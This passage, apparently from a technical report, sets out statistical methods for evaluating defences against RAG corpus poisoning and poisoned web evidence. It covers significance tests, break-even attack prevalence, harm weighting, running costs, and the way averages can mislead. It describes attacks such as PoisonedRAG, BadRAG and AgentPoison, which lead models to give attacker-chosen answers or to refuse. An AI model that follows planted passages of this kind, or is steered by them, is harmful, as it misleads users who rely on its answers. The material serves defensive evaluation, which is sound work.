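The Wilson interval also works when a count is zero. On HotpotQA with five poisoned passages, the score-gap detector intercepted none of 96 target-positive answers, which gives an interval from 0 to 3.8%. The simpler textbook formula would give an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the detector could never intercept such an answer.

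### Counting only the answers that change

Two defences tested on the same questions share whatever luck there was in choosing them. Comparing their separate intervals ignores this and usually makes the difference look less certain than it is. With P for prevented failures, J for introduced failures and N for the net reduction, the standard error for paired results is

standard error of N = √((P + J − N²) / n).

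On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, the warning prompt prevented 7 target-positive answers and introduced 19, so the total rose from 60 to 72. If the two runs had used different questions, this 12-point rise would have a margin of error of 13 points and could easily be due to chance. Pairing the answers by question reduces the margin to 10 points.

McNemar's test uses only the questions whose result changed. If the defence had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. With the warning prompt, 26 results changed, 7 in one direction and 19 in the other. The probability that 26 coin tosses would split at least this unevenly, called the p-value, is 0.029. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

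For TrustRAG, which prevented 20 failures and introduced 20, the p-value is 1 because the two counts are equal. However, 40 answers changed, so the p-value doesn't show that TrustRAG had no effect. The 95% interval for the net reduction runs from −12 to 13 points, so TrustRAG could be moderately harmful or moderately useful by this scoring rule. If it had prevented 2 failures and introduced 2, the p-value would also be 1, but the interval would extend only about 4 points either side of zero.

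Dahal and Xiong repeated the test with the two other encodings they had used to check the score-gap detector. The table gives the number of target-positive answers out of 100.

| Encoding | No defence | Prevented by TrustRAG | Introduced by TrustRAG | With TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Same length limit for all passages | 66 | 21 | 10 | 55 |
| Same limit, cosine similarity | 63 | 21 | 12 | 54 |

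The net reductions are 0, 11 and 9 points. McNemar's test gives p-values of 0.07 and 0.16 for the second and third rows, so neither reduction is significant. But a reader who saw only the main version might wrongly conclude that string matching had proved TrustRAG useless.

The result depends on the labels as much as on the test. The 16 preventions and 6 introductions that Dahal and Xiong confirmed by hand give a p-value of 0.05, but these counts leave out any changes in endorsement among the other 60 questions.

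### When questions share poisoned passages

McNemar's test treats every question as independent, but the questions in this experiment are not. PoisonedRAG's code plants passages for ten questions at a time, and all ten share them. If one passage is retrieved for several questions, their results may be correlated, and 100 questions then provide less information than 100 independent ones.

Dahal and Xiong allow for this with a grouped bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It works as follows.

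1. Divide the 100 questions into their ten groups.
2. Draw ten groups at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the difference between the two systems on the questions drawn, keeping each question's answers together.
4. Repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

One of their results compares TrustRAG with KeywordAgg on Natural Questions with one poisoned passage. The judge reached a definite verdict on both systems' answers for 77 questions. It found that TrustRAG endorsed the target on 7 of them and KeywordAgg on 18, a difference of 14.3 percentage points. The grouped bootstrap interval for this difference is 3.9 to 24.3 points. The interval excludes zero, so TrustRAG's lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen.

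McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion. The paper doesn't give the number of questions on which only one system endorsed the target, but the totals limit the possibilities. The p-value ranges from 0.001, if KeywordAgg alone endorsed the target on 11 questions and TrustRAG alone on none, to 0.04, if the counts were 18 and 7.

The interval accounts only for the choice of questions, not for the uncertain labels, which could shrink the lead to two points. 100 questions would be too few to distinguish a lead that small from chance.

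A bootstrap over only ten groups also tends to give intervals that are too narrow. For example, KeywordAgg lowered the number of target-positive answers on Natural Questions by 22, with a bootstrap interval of 15 to 28. If the 100 questions were independent, the interval could be no narrower than about 14 to 30, even if the defence introduced no failures. Shared passages should normally widen an interval, so this one is probably too narrow. An evaluator designing a new test can avoid the problem by planting passages separately for each question or by using many more groups.

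### Five reruns of the same 100 questions

Zhang and colleagues ran every RSB test five times and reported the averages. They omitted the variance because it was small, but it measures only how much the results change when the same questions are asked again. The uncertainty in an average over n questions and R reruns has two parts:

variance = (variation between questions) / n + (variation between reruns) / (nR).

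More reruns reduce only the second part, which was probably already small because RSB's models ran with little randomness. If the attack succeeded on the same 62 of 100 questions in every run, the variance between reruns would be zero, but the Wilson interval for the 62% would still be 52% to 71%. Twenty reruns would give the same interval, whereas running 500 questions once would narrow it to about 58% to 66%.

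Kumar and Sahaym make the same point about their own experiments. They used five random seeds (starting values for a program's random choices), but the retrieved passages were almost identical each time, so the variation between seeds was bound to be close to zero. They instead used a paired bootstrap over the 40 test questions, keeping the results from all five seeds together.

The resulting intervals are wide. On legal documents, TrustRAG's first stage flagged 8.8 points more clean passages than the researchers' own scorer, but the interval runs from −4.2 to 21.1. The 2,000 decisions about passages in this comparison came from only 40 questions.

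### How many questions are enough

The smallest difference that a test can reliably detect depends on the number of questions and on how many results change. For a paired comparison at the 5% level, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly

2.8 × √(c / n),

where c is the share of questions whose result differs between the two systems. The table gives this difference in percentage points, and the Wilson interval for a rate of 60%.

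| Questions | Interval for a rate of 60% | Detectable if 20% of results change | Detectable if 40% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 to 74 | 20 | 28 |
| 100 | 50 to 69 | 13 | 18 |
| 500 | 56 to 64 | 6 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 57 to 63 | 4 | 6 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. TrustRAG changed 40% of the results on HotpotQA, so a test with 100 questions would reliably detect only effects of about 18 percentage points or more. If TrustRAG's true benefit were 10 points, the result would be significant only about one time in three. Finding "no significant difference" between two defences on 100 questions is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good.

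Dekel and colleagues used 1,000 randomly chosen questions per dataset and tested the differences with a paired t-test, which gives similar results to McNemar's test on samples of this size. Their reductions in ASR, such as the fall from 68% to 41% on HotpotQA, are far beyond sampling error. But a one-point difference, like that between Discern&Answer and the undefended system when scored by the judge, would be hard to establish even with 1,000 questions.

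### Testing hundreds of differences

RSB combines seven defences, thirteen attacks and fifteen datasets, which makes 1,365 comparisons with the undefended system for ASR alone. If none of the defences had any effect, testing each comparison at the 5% level would still produce up to about 68 significant results.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. If all the changed answers go in the same direction, six are enough for significance under McNemar's test when it is run once, but sixteen are needed when it is run 1,365 times. TrustRAG's reduction from 62% to 5% on Natural Questions would easily pass, but many moderate effects would not.

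Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Dahal and Xiong report eight comparisons of TrustRAG with other defences under the judge. The smallest lead, 14.3 points on Natural Questions, has a p-value of at most 0.04. It might fail under Bonferroni, which would require a p-value below 0.006. The other seven leads all have p-values of about 0.001 or less, so they pass Holm's earlier comparisons. The 14.3-point lead is then tested against the full 0.05 and passes.

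Evaluators can also reduce the number of tests by naming the main comparison before running anything. This might be accuracy under one current attack, with one poisoned passage, on the corpus most like the one in use. They can treat the remaining comparisons as exploratory and check any surprising result on new questions. They also need new questions to estimate how good the winner is, because the top defence in a large table probably had some luck. If seven defences each had a true accuracy of 60% and their errors were independent, the highest score on a 100-question test would average about 67%.

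RSB uses the same 100 questions for all seven targeted attacks on a dataset, and again for the enlarged versions of that dataset, so consistent results across them are weaker evidence than they appear. If those questions happen to suit TrustRAG, it will do well in all 21 of the resulting comparisons. To check for this, a second sample of 100 questions would be more useful than another attack on the first sample.

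## Weighing lost accuracy against gained robustness

Even a large, statistically sound gain under attack may not make a defence worth running, because the defence may lower accuracy on questions that nobody attacked. Two trivial systems resist poisoning completely and give a useful minimum standard for every other defence.

### Never answering and never retrieving

A system that always abstains has an ASR of zero in a targeted attack, but its accuracy is also zero.

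A system that answers without retrieval is a stronger baseline. Poison in the corpus can't affect it, so its accuracy with or without an attack is M, the share of questions the model can answer from memory. Measuring M takes one run per model and question set.

A defended RAG system should have a clean accuracy clearly above M, the model's accuracy without retrieval. Otherwise the operator could switch retrieval off and get the same accuracy at lower cost, with no risk from the corpus. RobustRAG fails this test in the HotpotQA results of Zhou and colleagues. Its clean accuracy was 54%, while the same model scored 57% with no passages. The three-point difference could be due to chance, but retrieval had raised the undefended system's accuracy to 78%, and RobustRAG lost all of that benefit. AstuteRAG (76%) and TrustRAG (78%) pass.

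Without M, the model's accuracy with no retrieved text, even a large recovery is hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues report that the PoisonedRAG attack reduced the undefended system's accuracy to zero on three datasets, and that the RobustRAG defence raised accuracy to 63% on Natural Questions, 57% on MS-MARCO and 53% on HotpotQA. The answering model was GPT-3.5, which may answer a similar share of these questions correctly without retrieval.

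M is close to zero for questions about a company's internal files, where almost any working defence would pass.

### When one defence dominates another

An evaluator can plot each defence as a point, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy under attack on the vertical. A system that always abstains is at the origin, and one that never retrieves is on the diagonal at (M, M). One defence dominates another if it is at least as accurate in both conditions and more accurate in at least one. The defences that no other dominates form the undominated set, or Pareto frontier.

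Shen and colleagues' results show how little we may be able to conclude from this set of measurements. They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to answer questions from Natural Questions, and the attacker's document, which contained a planted instruction, ranked first among 50. All figures are percentages.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.0 | 39.4 | ReliabilityRAG |
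| AstuteRAG | 64.2 | 10.6 | none |
| InstructRAG | 63.8 | 14.2 | none |
| ReliabilityRAG | 58.0 | 50.4 | none |
| RobustRAG | 53.6 | 52.8 | none |

All four defences are undominated, but they are not equally good. AstuteRAG is 6 points more accurate than ReliabilityRAG without an attack but 40 points less accurate under one. An operator can use the plot to rule out the undefended system, but not to choose among the defences.

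Very small differences can also decide what belongs to the set. AstuteRAG is in it only because its clean accuracy is 0.4 points higher than InstructRAG's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The set also depends on the attack. When the planted document ranked last instead of first, AstuteRAG dominated InstructRAG and ReliabilityRAG dominated RobustRAG, leaving only two in the set.

Every point on such a plot should be measured under the same attack. Yu and colleagues call Cordon-MAS's answer rate of 60% on clean questions Pareto-optimal, based on a curve for which they varied the number of poisoned documents from one to five. But the attacker chooses that number, so the operator cannot choose between the points on the curve. The undefended system has a far higher ASR but answers every clean question, so neither system dominates the other on those two measures.

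### Expected accuracy and break-even prevalence

An operator who knew how often attacks occur could combine the two accuracies into one. Let q be the attack prevalence, the share of questions whose retrieved passages include poison. Then

expected accuracy with the defence = (1 − q)A_c1 + qA_p1

expected accuracy without it = (1 − q)A_c0 + qA_p0.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives qR − (1 − q)C, where C is the clean cost and R is the recovery. The defence breaks even when this difference is zero, at a prevalence of

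q* = C / (C + R).

If C and R are both positive, the defence raises expected accuracy only when q is above q*. If it does not lower accuracy on clean questions and raises it under attack, it is worth having at any prevalence above zero. If it lowers accuracy in both conditions, it is not worth having at any prevalence.

Suppose a defence recovers 41 points of accuracy on poisoned questions, as Zhang and colleagues measured for TrustRAG on Natural Questions, and loses 8 points on clean ones, an invented figure because they didn't report one. Then q* = 0.08 / 0.49, or about 16%. If 1% of 10,000 questions are poisoned, the defence recovers about 41 correct answers on the 100 poisoned questions and loses about 792 on the other 9,900.

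To break even at a prevalence of 1%, this defence would have to lower accuracy on clean questions by no more than 0.41 points. Few tests could confirm a loss that small. Even if the defence changed only 5% of the results on clean questions, a test would need more than 20,000 questions to reliably detect a difference of 0.41 points.

The same calculation can compare two defences if one of them takes the place of the undefended system. In the results of Shen and colleagues, AstuteRAG has the highest expected accuracy when fewer than 10% of questions are poisoned, InstructRAG from 10% to 14%, ReliabilityRAG from 14% to 65%, and RobustRAG above 65%. InstructRAG's narrow range is probably not meaningful, because its results are so close to AstuteRAG's.

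*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with RevPRAG, reports all four conditions for a range of defences. The system retrieved eight passages, and the poisoning rate was 20%. The results are for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with Vicuna-7B, an open model. RAGForensics uses a language model to examine the retrieved passages over several rounds and remove those it classifies as poisoned. C and R are in points, and the other figures are percentages.

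| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR | C | R | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67 | 31 | 45 | – | – | – |
| RAGForensics | 60 | 58 | 3 | 7 | 27 | 21 |
| PRA-RAG | 53 | 49 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 44 |
| TrustRAG | 51 | 49 | 6 | 16 | 18 | 47 |
| AstuteRAG | 50 | 44 | 19 | 17 | 13 | 57 |
| RobustRAG | 48 | 40 | 8 | 19 | 9 | 68 |
| InstructRAG | 33 | 10 | 11 | 34 | −21 | none |

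Every defence greatly reduces the attack success rate, but even the best raises expected accuracy only if more than a fifth of all questions are poisoned. These break-even points apply only to Vicuna. With Mistral-7B on the same dataset, RobustRAG was more accurate than the undefended system both without attack (67% against 61%) and under attack (66% against 26%), so it would be worth running at any prevalence of poisoning. RAGForensics lost 20 points of accuracy on clean data with Mistral-7B, and its break-even point (q*) rose to 57%.

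### When a captured answer costs more than a refusal

Expected accuracy treats "Mount Fuji", "K2" and "I don't know" as equally bad. In practice, an answer chosen by an attacker may do far more damage than a refusal. An evaluator can allow for this by giving each correct answer a value of 1, each captured answer a value of −h, and everything else a value of 0. The harm weight h is the number of correct answers that one captured answer cancels out. The break-even prevalence becomes

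q* = (C + hH) / (C + hH + R + hN),

where N is the net reduction in target answers under attack and H is the change in target answers on clean questions.

In the hypothetical case, C is 8 points and R is 41. TrustRAG's reduction in ASR on Natural Questions gives an N of 57 points, and H can be taken as zero.

| Harm weight h | Break-even prevalence q* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
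| 10 | 1.3% |

The choice of h can therefore matter more than the choice of defence. It can even justify a defence that lowers accuracy both with and without an attack. Choudhary and colleagues tested the keyword variant of RobustRAG on multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, with Mistral-7B and one PoisonedRAG passage in ten. Accuracy fell from 81% to 58% without an attack and from 62% to 55% under attack, so on accuracy alone the defence never breaks even. But the ASR also fell, from 30% to 6%. With h = 1 the defence breaks even at a prevalence of 58%, and with h = 5 at 17%, assuming that it doesn't change the number of target answers on clean questions.

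Other wrong answers may also need a weight, because a user can act on a confident mistake but not on a refusal. Suppose each ordinary wrong answer scores −1 and the defence in the hypothetical case never abstains, so every correct answer it loses becomes a wrong one. With h = 5, q* then rises from 2.4% to 4.9%.

For a defence that abstains often, this second weight can determine which system scores higher even without an attack. On clean Natural Questions, Cordon-MAS answered 39% of all questions correctly and 3% incorrectly, while the undefended system answered 66% correctly and 14% incorrectly. If partly correct answers and refusals count as zero, Cordon-MAS scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 2.5 times the credit for a correct one. On MS-MARCO the threshold is about 0.4, and on SciFact Cordon-MAS scores higher even with no penalty for wrong answers.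 A medical service might reasonably choose Cordon-MAS on all three datasets, but a trivia app probably wouldn't on Natural Questions.

In a refusal attack, each "I don't know" should carry the weight h instead.

### Unknown prevalence and chosen questions

Operators rarely know q, and detector alarms are a poor guide to it because most alarms are false when attacks are rare. The break-even figure is still useful because operators can use it without a precise estimate of q. If q* is 16%, an operator needs to judge only whether more than about one question in six is likely to be poisoned, which seems very unlikely for most systems.

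Uncertainty in C and R also makes q* uncertain. If a defence changes the results on 20 of 100 clean questions and lowers accuracy by 8 points, the margin of error on that loss is about 9 points. With R fixed at 41 points, q* could then be anywhere from 0 to 29%.

Attackers choose their questions, but the formula treats poisoned questions as a random sample. An attacker will prefer questions that matter to someone, such as which product to buy, and questions on which the defence is weak. A_p1 may therefore be lower than in the test, and h may be higher. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate can replace A_p1 with certified accuracy, where a certificate exists.

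Prevalence also varies by subject. If product recommendations make up 1% of a system's questions and 30% of those are poisoned, overall prevalence is about 0.3%, far below a q* of 16%, but prevalence among the recommendation questions is well above q*. The operator could run the defence only on those questions, provided the evaluator has measured C and R on questions of that kind.

The attack prevalence q also doesn't stay fixed after the operator chooses whether to use a defence. Attackers may target a system more often if they know it is undefended, so a low q measured while a defence was running isn't a safe reason to remove that defence.

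### Setting a minimum accuracy instead

Tan and colleagues avoid both q and h by treating the choice as a constrained problem, as Zhou and colleagues also do:

minimise ASR, subject to accuracy ≥ θ,

where θ is the lowest accuracy that the user will accept. The formula measures both quantities on poisoned retrieval, so it sets a minimum for A_p1 and places no limit on clean cost.

The paper's own results show that this rule can miss a better trade-off. With Vicuna-7B on Natural Questions and θ at 45%, it selects PRA-RAG, which has an ASR of 1% and 49% accuracy under attack. With θ at 50%, it selects RAGForensics, which has an ASR of 3% and 58% accuracy under attack. Most operators would probably prefer RAGForensics at either setting, because its ASR is only 2 points higher and it is 9 points more accurate under attack and 7 points more accurate on clean questions.

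The rule can also select a system that never retrieves. If the model could answer 45% of the questions from memory, switching retrieval off would satisfy the lower constraint, and no attack on the corpus could succeed. A second constraint would prevent this:

A_c0 − A_c1 ≤ c,

where c is the largest clean cost that the operator will accept. With c at 10 points, RAGForensics is the only defence in the table that qualifies.

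PRA-RAG retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three and turns each group into a vector. It then selects the group at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of the vectors, and passes a weighted average of that group's three passage vectors to the model. The argument for this method depends on most groups containing no poisoned passages. This is true when one of the eight passages is poisoned, since 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but not when two are, since only 20 are clean. The accompanying proof limits how far the vectors can shift, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

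### Ten search agents and a defensive prompt

The most detailed recent study of this trade-off is *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It tested ten models as search agents on 120 shopping questions, using a controlled collection of 72,039 real web pages. For the attacked runs, the study added 770 pages promoting brands that don't exist. These pages came in three versions, which made the same false claims with increasingly convincing support. Each agent could search and open pages for up to ten rounds before making a recommendation.

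The researchers ran every model with an ordinary prompt and with one that urged caution about poisoned evidence. The fooled rate is the share of runs that ended with the agent recommending a fake brand, counting only runs in which it encountered one. A language-model judge also rated the usefulness of each final answer from 0 to 2. The fooled rates below are unweighted averages over the three versions of the poison. Each cell gives the figure for the ordinary prompt first, then the figure for the defensive one.

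| Model | Fooled rate (per cent) | Utility under attack | Utility on clean pages | Extra tokens (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0 → 23.4 | 1.69 → 1.42 | 1.35 → 1.28 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6 → 41.8 | 1.74 → 1.59 | 1.53 → 1.48 | 28 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.2 → 18.0 | 1.72 → 1.56 | 1.43 → 1.52 | 20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55.2 → 40.4 | 1.84 → 1.65 | 1.42 → 1.50 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62.8 → 51.1 | 1.57 → 1.56 | 1.18 → 1.23 | 18 |
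| MiniMax-M3 | 40.6 → 34.3 | 1.74 → 1.68 | 1.45 → 1.44 | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34.5 → 24.3 | 1.78 → 1.58 | 1.43 → 1.41 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 62.8 → 46.1 | 1.84 → 1.75 | 1.53 → 1.57 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 61.8 → 37.1 | 1.80 → 1.62 | 1.53 → 1.45 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1 → 29.0 | 1.76 → 1.58 | 1.34 → 1.34 | 34 |

The defensive prompt lowered every model's average fooled rate, though GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by less than a point. It also lowered utility under attack for all ten models. Bi and colleagues present this as a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

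On clean pages, utility fell for five models, rose for four and stayed the same for one, with an average change of almost exactly zero. By this measure, an operator whose agent seldom encounters poisoned pages would notice little difference in the answers.

Even the loss under attack may be partly an artefact of the scoring. For every model and both prompts, the judge rated answers based on poisoned pages as more useful than answers based on clean ones. The judge wasn't told which brands were fake, so it probably gave credit for well-supported recommendations of products that don't exist. A defence that correctly removed those recommendations would then lose utility points. Rescoring the same answers with a judge that is told which brands are fake would show how much of the loss is real.

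Bi and colleagues find no single best configuration. By the averages in the table, four of the ten models with the defensive prompt are undominated on fooled rate and utility under attack: Kimi K3 (the hardest to fool), Qwen3.8-27B, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (the highest utility). But the researchers drew this frontier using only defended configurations. Qwen3.8-27B with the ordinary prompt dominates the defended Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with a lower fooled rate (34.5% against 46.1%) and slightly higher utility (1.78 against 1.75). The plot should include undefended systems too, since changing the model may be better than adding a defence.

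### Running costs

Bi and colleagues report the extra computation at inference separately from robustness and utility. On average, the defensive prompt added 1.8 searches and page visits per question and increased token use by 24.5%. The drop in fooled rate was not proportional to the extra tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 used 52% more tokens and its fooled rate fell by 17 points, while GLM-5.2 used 9% more and its fooled rate fell by 15.

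In ordinary RAG systems, the number of calls a defence makes to the answering model roughly indicates how long the defence takes to run. The times below are averages that Tan and colleagues measured on Natural Questions.

| Defence | Calls to the answering model per question | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| PRA-RAG | 1 | 6.0 seconds |
| InstructRAG, with examples in the prompt | 1 | 6.9 seconds |
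| AstuteRAG | several | 13.7 seconds |
| RobustRAG, keyword variant | 1 per group of passages, plus 1 | 27.0 seconds |
| ReliabilityRAG | 11 for 10 passages, or 21 for 20 samples | – |
| Cordon-MAS | 3 to 4 | 2.2 times the latency and 2.8 times the cost of no defence |
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 1 | "slight" overhead |

Tan and colleagues give no time for the undefended system, so readers can use their figures to rank four defences by speed but not to tell how much delay each one adds. More model calls also don't always mean much more delay. ReliabilityRAG's answers from separate passages don't depend on one another, so an operator with enough hardware can produce them at the same time and wait little longer than for one, although the computing bill would be the same as for producing them in turn.

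The call counts leave out work done by small models. RAGuard uses GPT-2 to score both halves of fifteen passages, and ReliabilityRAG's contradiction checker compares up to 45 pairs of answers for ten passages. The AV Filter's calls are harder to count. Choudhary and colleagues say its attention scores need no extra passes through the model, but for ten passages with at most one to remove, their published algorithm appears to use the model up to three times: to sort the passages, to check them and to answer from those that remain.

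An operator can sometimes save money by dropping part of a defence. Without the component that checks whether the approved evidence is sufficient, Cordon-MAS needs only two calls, and its running time for 50 SciFact questions fell from 41 minutes to 17, but the average attack success rate (ASR) over five datasets rose from 6% to 29%.

These costs apply to every question, including those nobody attacked. Cordon-MAS, which lowered the average ASR by about 25 points, adds 1.8 times the cost of an undefended answer. If 1% of questions are poisoned, preventing one successful attack costs as much as answering about 700 questions without the defence.

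## What averages over datasets, models and attacks hide

The estimate that preventing one attack takes the resources of about 700 ordinary answers uses Cordon-MAS's average reduction in attack success rate (ASR) over five datasets, roughly 25 points. On a dataset where the defence lowered ASR by only 5 points, the estimate would be 3,600 answers. The average also depends on how much weight each dataset, model and attack is given, and that choice can determine which defence ranks first.

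### Thirteen attacks, summarised in three ways

RSB tests its defences against thirteen attacks on Natural Questions. In the results that Zhang and colleagues publish, the attacks' success rates average 28.7% against InstructRAG and 27.5% against RobustRAG, so RobustRAG is slightly ahead. Separate averages for each type of attack show how differently the two defences behave (rates in per cent).

| | Number of attacks | InstructRAG | RobustRAG |
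|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted attacks | 7 | 50 | 27 |
| Refusal attacks | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| Trigger-based attacks | 3 | 6 | 31 |
| Average, each attack counted equally | 13 | 28.7 | 27.5 |
| Average, each type counted equally | – | 19 | 28 |
| Worst type | – | 50 | 31 |

Apart from rounding, the two averages for InstructRAG are

each attack counted equally: (7 × 50 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 13

each type counted equally: (50 + 2 + 6) / 3.

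InstructRAG wins clearly when the three types count equally, and RobustRAG wins clearly on the worst type. The first average favours RobustRAG only because seven of the thirteen attacks are targeted. If targeted attacks have weight w and the other two types share the rest equally, the two defences tie when

50w + 4(1 − w) = 27w + 28(1 − w),

which gives a w of about 51%. RSB's mix of attacks sets w at 7/13, or 54%. That figure reflects how many attacks of each type the benchmark includes, and real attackers may have quite different preferences. The 51% is more useful to an operator than either average, because the operator only has to judge whether targeted attacks make up more than about half of the threat.

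The two averages are so close that removing a single attack can change the order. InstructRAG's thirteen rates add up to only about 15 points more than RobustRAG's. Dropping any one of five targeted attacks puts InstructRAG ahead: the two versions of PoisonedRAG, two variants of CorruptRAG (the one-passage attack of Zhang, Chen and colleagues) and a gradient-based attack called AGGD. Including several variants of the same attack also gives that attack extra weight. A benchmark that added a third version of PoisonedRAG would move the averages further in RobustRAG's favour without testing a new kind of threat.

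A deeper problem with averaging over these types is that "success" means a captured answer in a targeted attack and a refusal in the other two. RobustRAG refused 14% of the Natural Questions queries in the Phantom run, where the attack failed completely, so perhaps half of the refusals in its 25% and 31% would occur without an attack. Liu and colleagues warn against pooling scores that measure different events. Their examples of "protection" include planting a watermark that reveals later use of a database, blocking unauthorised users and keeping answers accurate despite poison. Captured answers and refusals are more alike than those are, but averaging them still treats them as equally harmful.

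Even attacks of the same type can have very different success rates, which an average hides. With no defence, the three trigger-based attacks succeeded on 0%, 35% and at least 99% of the Natural Questions queries, an average of about 45%.

### Averages over datasets

The 35% is for BadRAG, whose success also depends heavily on the dataset. Without a defence, its success rate averaged 14% across five datasets, but it succeeded on 35% of questions from Natural Questions, 30% from HotpotQA, 6% from MS-MARCO and none from BoolQ or SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

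Including datasets where the attack fails in the average makes every defence look less useful. If a defence halved BadRAG's success rate on every dataset, the average would fall by 7 points, although the rate on Natural Questions would fall by more than 17. BoolQ and SQuAD are still worth running, because any refusal that appears there when the defence is turned on is a failure the defence introduced. But a benchmark should report their results separately from those that measure protection.

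Averaging over all fifteen of RSB's datasets has the same effect on a larger scale. Ten of them are enlarged versions, whose extra correct passages can protect even an undefended system.

An average can also hide an error. Zhang and colleagues adapted AgentPoison, an attack on the memory and knowledge bases of AI agents, and report an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% to 100% on four of the five original datasets. For the fifth, BoolQ, their summary of undefended results gives an ASR of 0% and an accuracy of 100%, but their detailed results for the same run give an ASR of 100% and an accuracy of 0%. The summary and the detailed results agree on the other BoolQ figures, so the summary probably swaps these two. The average ASR over the five datasets is 80% using the summary's figure for BoolQ and nearly 100% using the detailed one. An ASR of 0% beside four near 100% looks like a possible error,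 but a reader who saw only the 80% average would have no reason to check.

The effect of a defence also varies between datasets. In Dahal and Xiong's tests with one poisoned passage, KeywordAgg's net reduction in target-positive answers was 0 points on HotpotQA (95% interval −10 to 9) and 22 points on Natural Questions (15 to 28). The average, 11 points, lies outside both intervals. The judge's counts of endorsed targets show the same contrast, falling by 1 on HotpotQA and by 22 on Natural Questions, so it doesn't depend on string matching. An operator whose users ask questions that need facts from several articles, as HotpotQA's do, should expect a result closer to 0 than to 11. Two results this far apart give almost no indication of how well the defence would work on a third kind of question.

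A single unusual dataset can decide a ranking. Over RSB's seven targeted attacks and five original datasets, the average attack success rate is 56% with AstuteRAG and 59% with InstructRAG, so AstuteRAG ranks higher (lower is better). Without BoolQ, which has yes/no questions and is the least typical of the five datasets, the averages are 66% and 61%, and InstructRAG ranks higher. On BoolQ alone, the rates are roughly 16% with AstuteRAG and 51% with InstructRAG, a gap large enough to reverse the ranking.

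Detectors' false-alarm rates are uneven in the same way. Kumar and Sahaym report the share of clean passages that each filter flagged, averaged over four corpora. They also report the results for financial documents separately, so readers can work out the average for the other three (all figures in per cent).

| Filter | Average over four corpora | Financial documents | Average over the other three |
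|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate filter | 3.9 | 15.0 | 0.2 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 24.4 | 66.5 | 10 |

A bank that chose the duplicate filter for its average false-alarm rate of 3.9% would get nearly four times as many false alarms as it expected, while most other operators would get hardly any.

A difference that looks like an effect of the corpus sometimes has another cause. Kumar and Sahaym's perplexity filter missed all of PoisonedRAG's own passages on Natural Questions but only 6% of the poison on medical documents. The researchers had made the medical poison from their own template, which imitated PoisonedRAG, and its wording was much easier to recognise. An average miss rate of 53% would combine two corpora and two ways of writing poison, so readers couldn't tell which mattered.

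### Averages over models

Zhang and colleagues also compared ten answering models and found that Claude resisted poisoning better than the others. An average over all ten would therefore understate Claude's resistance and overstate that of most of the others. Models from the same family can behave much more alike. When GPT-4.1 wrote the poison for PoisonedRAG, the attack's success rates against four GPT models were within 3 points of each other. If a benchmark includes four models from one company and one from another, an unweighted average mostly describes the first company's models.

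The benchmark dates from May 2025, and the companies have since replaced all of these models, so Claude's advantage in that test may not hold for the models people use in late 2026. Unlike its comparison of attacks, RSB's comparison of defences uses only GPT-4o-mini to answer the questions, so it can't show whether TrustRAG or RobustRAG would keep its ranking with another model.

Bi and colleagues more recently tested shopping agents running on ten models available in 2026. With the ordinary prompt, the fooled rate averaged 47%, but six models were between 34% and 43% and the other four between 55% and 63%, so none was close to the average. The defensive prompt lowered the average by 13 points, with reductions ranging from less than 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 25 points for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

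All ten models at least moved in the same direction. Dahal and Xiong's warning prompt had the opposite effect on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, raising the number of endorsed targets on HotpotQA from 35 to 61 in 100. The two tests differ in the wording of the prompt, the task, and the age and size of the models, and the shopping agents could search again when results looked suspicious. Averaging the 13-point fall and the 26-point rise would suggest that warnings do some harm, but it is more useful to find out which of those differences makes them help or harm.

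A change of model can also turn a clean cost into a gain. In Tan and colleagues' PRA-RAG results on Natural Questions, RobustRAG lost 19 points of clean accuracy with Vicuna-7B but gained 6 with Mistral-7B. The recovery under attack was 9 points with Vicuna and 40 with Mistral. Averaging over the two models gives a clean cost of 6.5 points and a recovery of 24.5, so the break-even attack prevalence would be

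6.5 / (6.5 + 24.5) = 21%.

The break-even prevalence for Vicuna is 68%, and with Mistral the defence is worth having at any prevalence. If 30% of questions were poisoned, an operator using Vicuna who relied on the 21% calculated from averages would switch on a defence that lowered overall accuracy. Anything based on C and R should therefore be calculated separately for each model.

### Averaging percentage reductions

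Researchers often describe a defence by the relative reduction in ASR. Suppose a defence lowers the ASR from 94% to 47% on one dataset and from 4% to 0% on another, with 100 questions in each. The relative reductions are 50% and 100%, which average to 75%. But across both datasets, the number of successful attacks falls from 98 to 47, a reduction of 52%.

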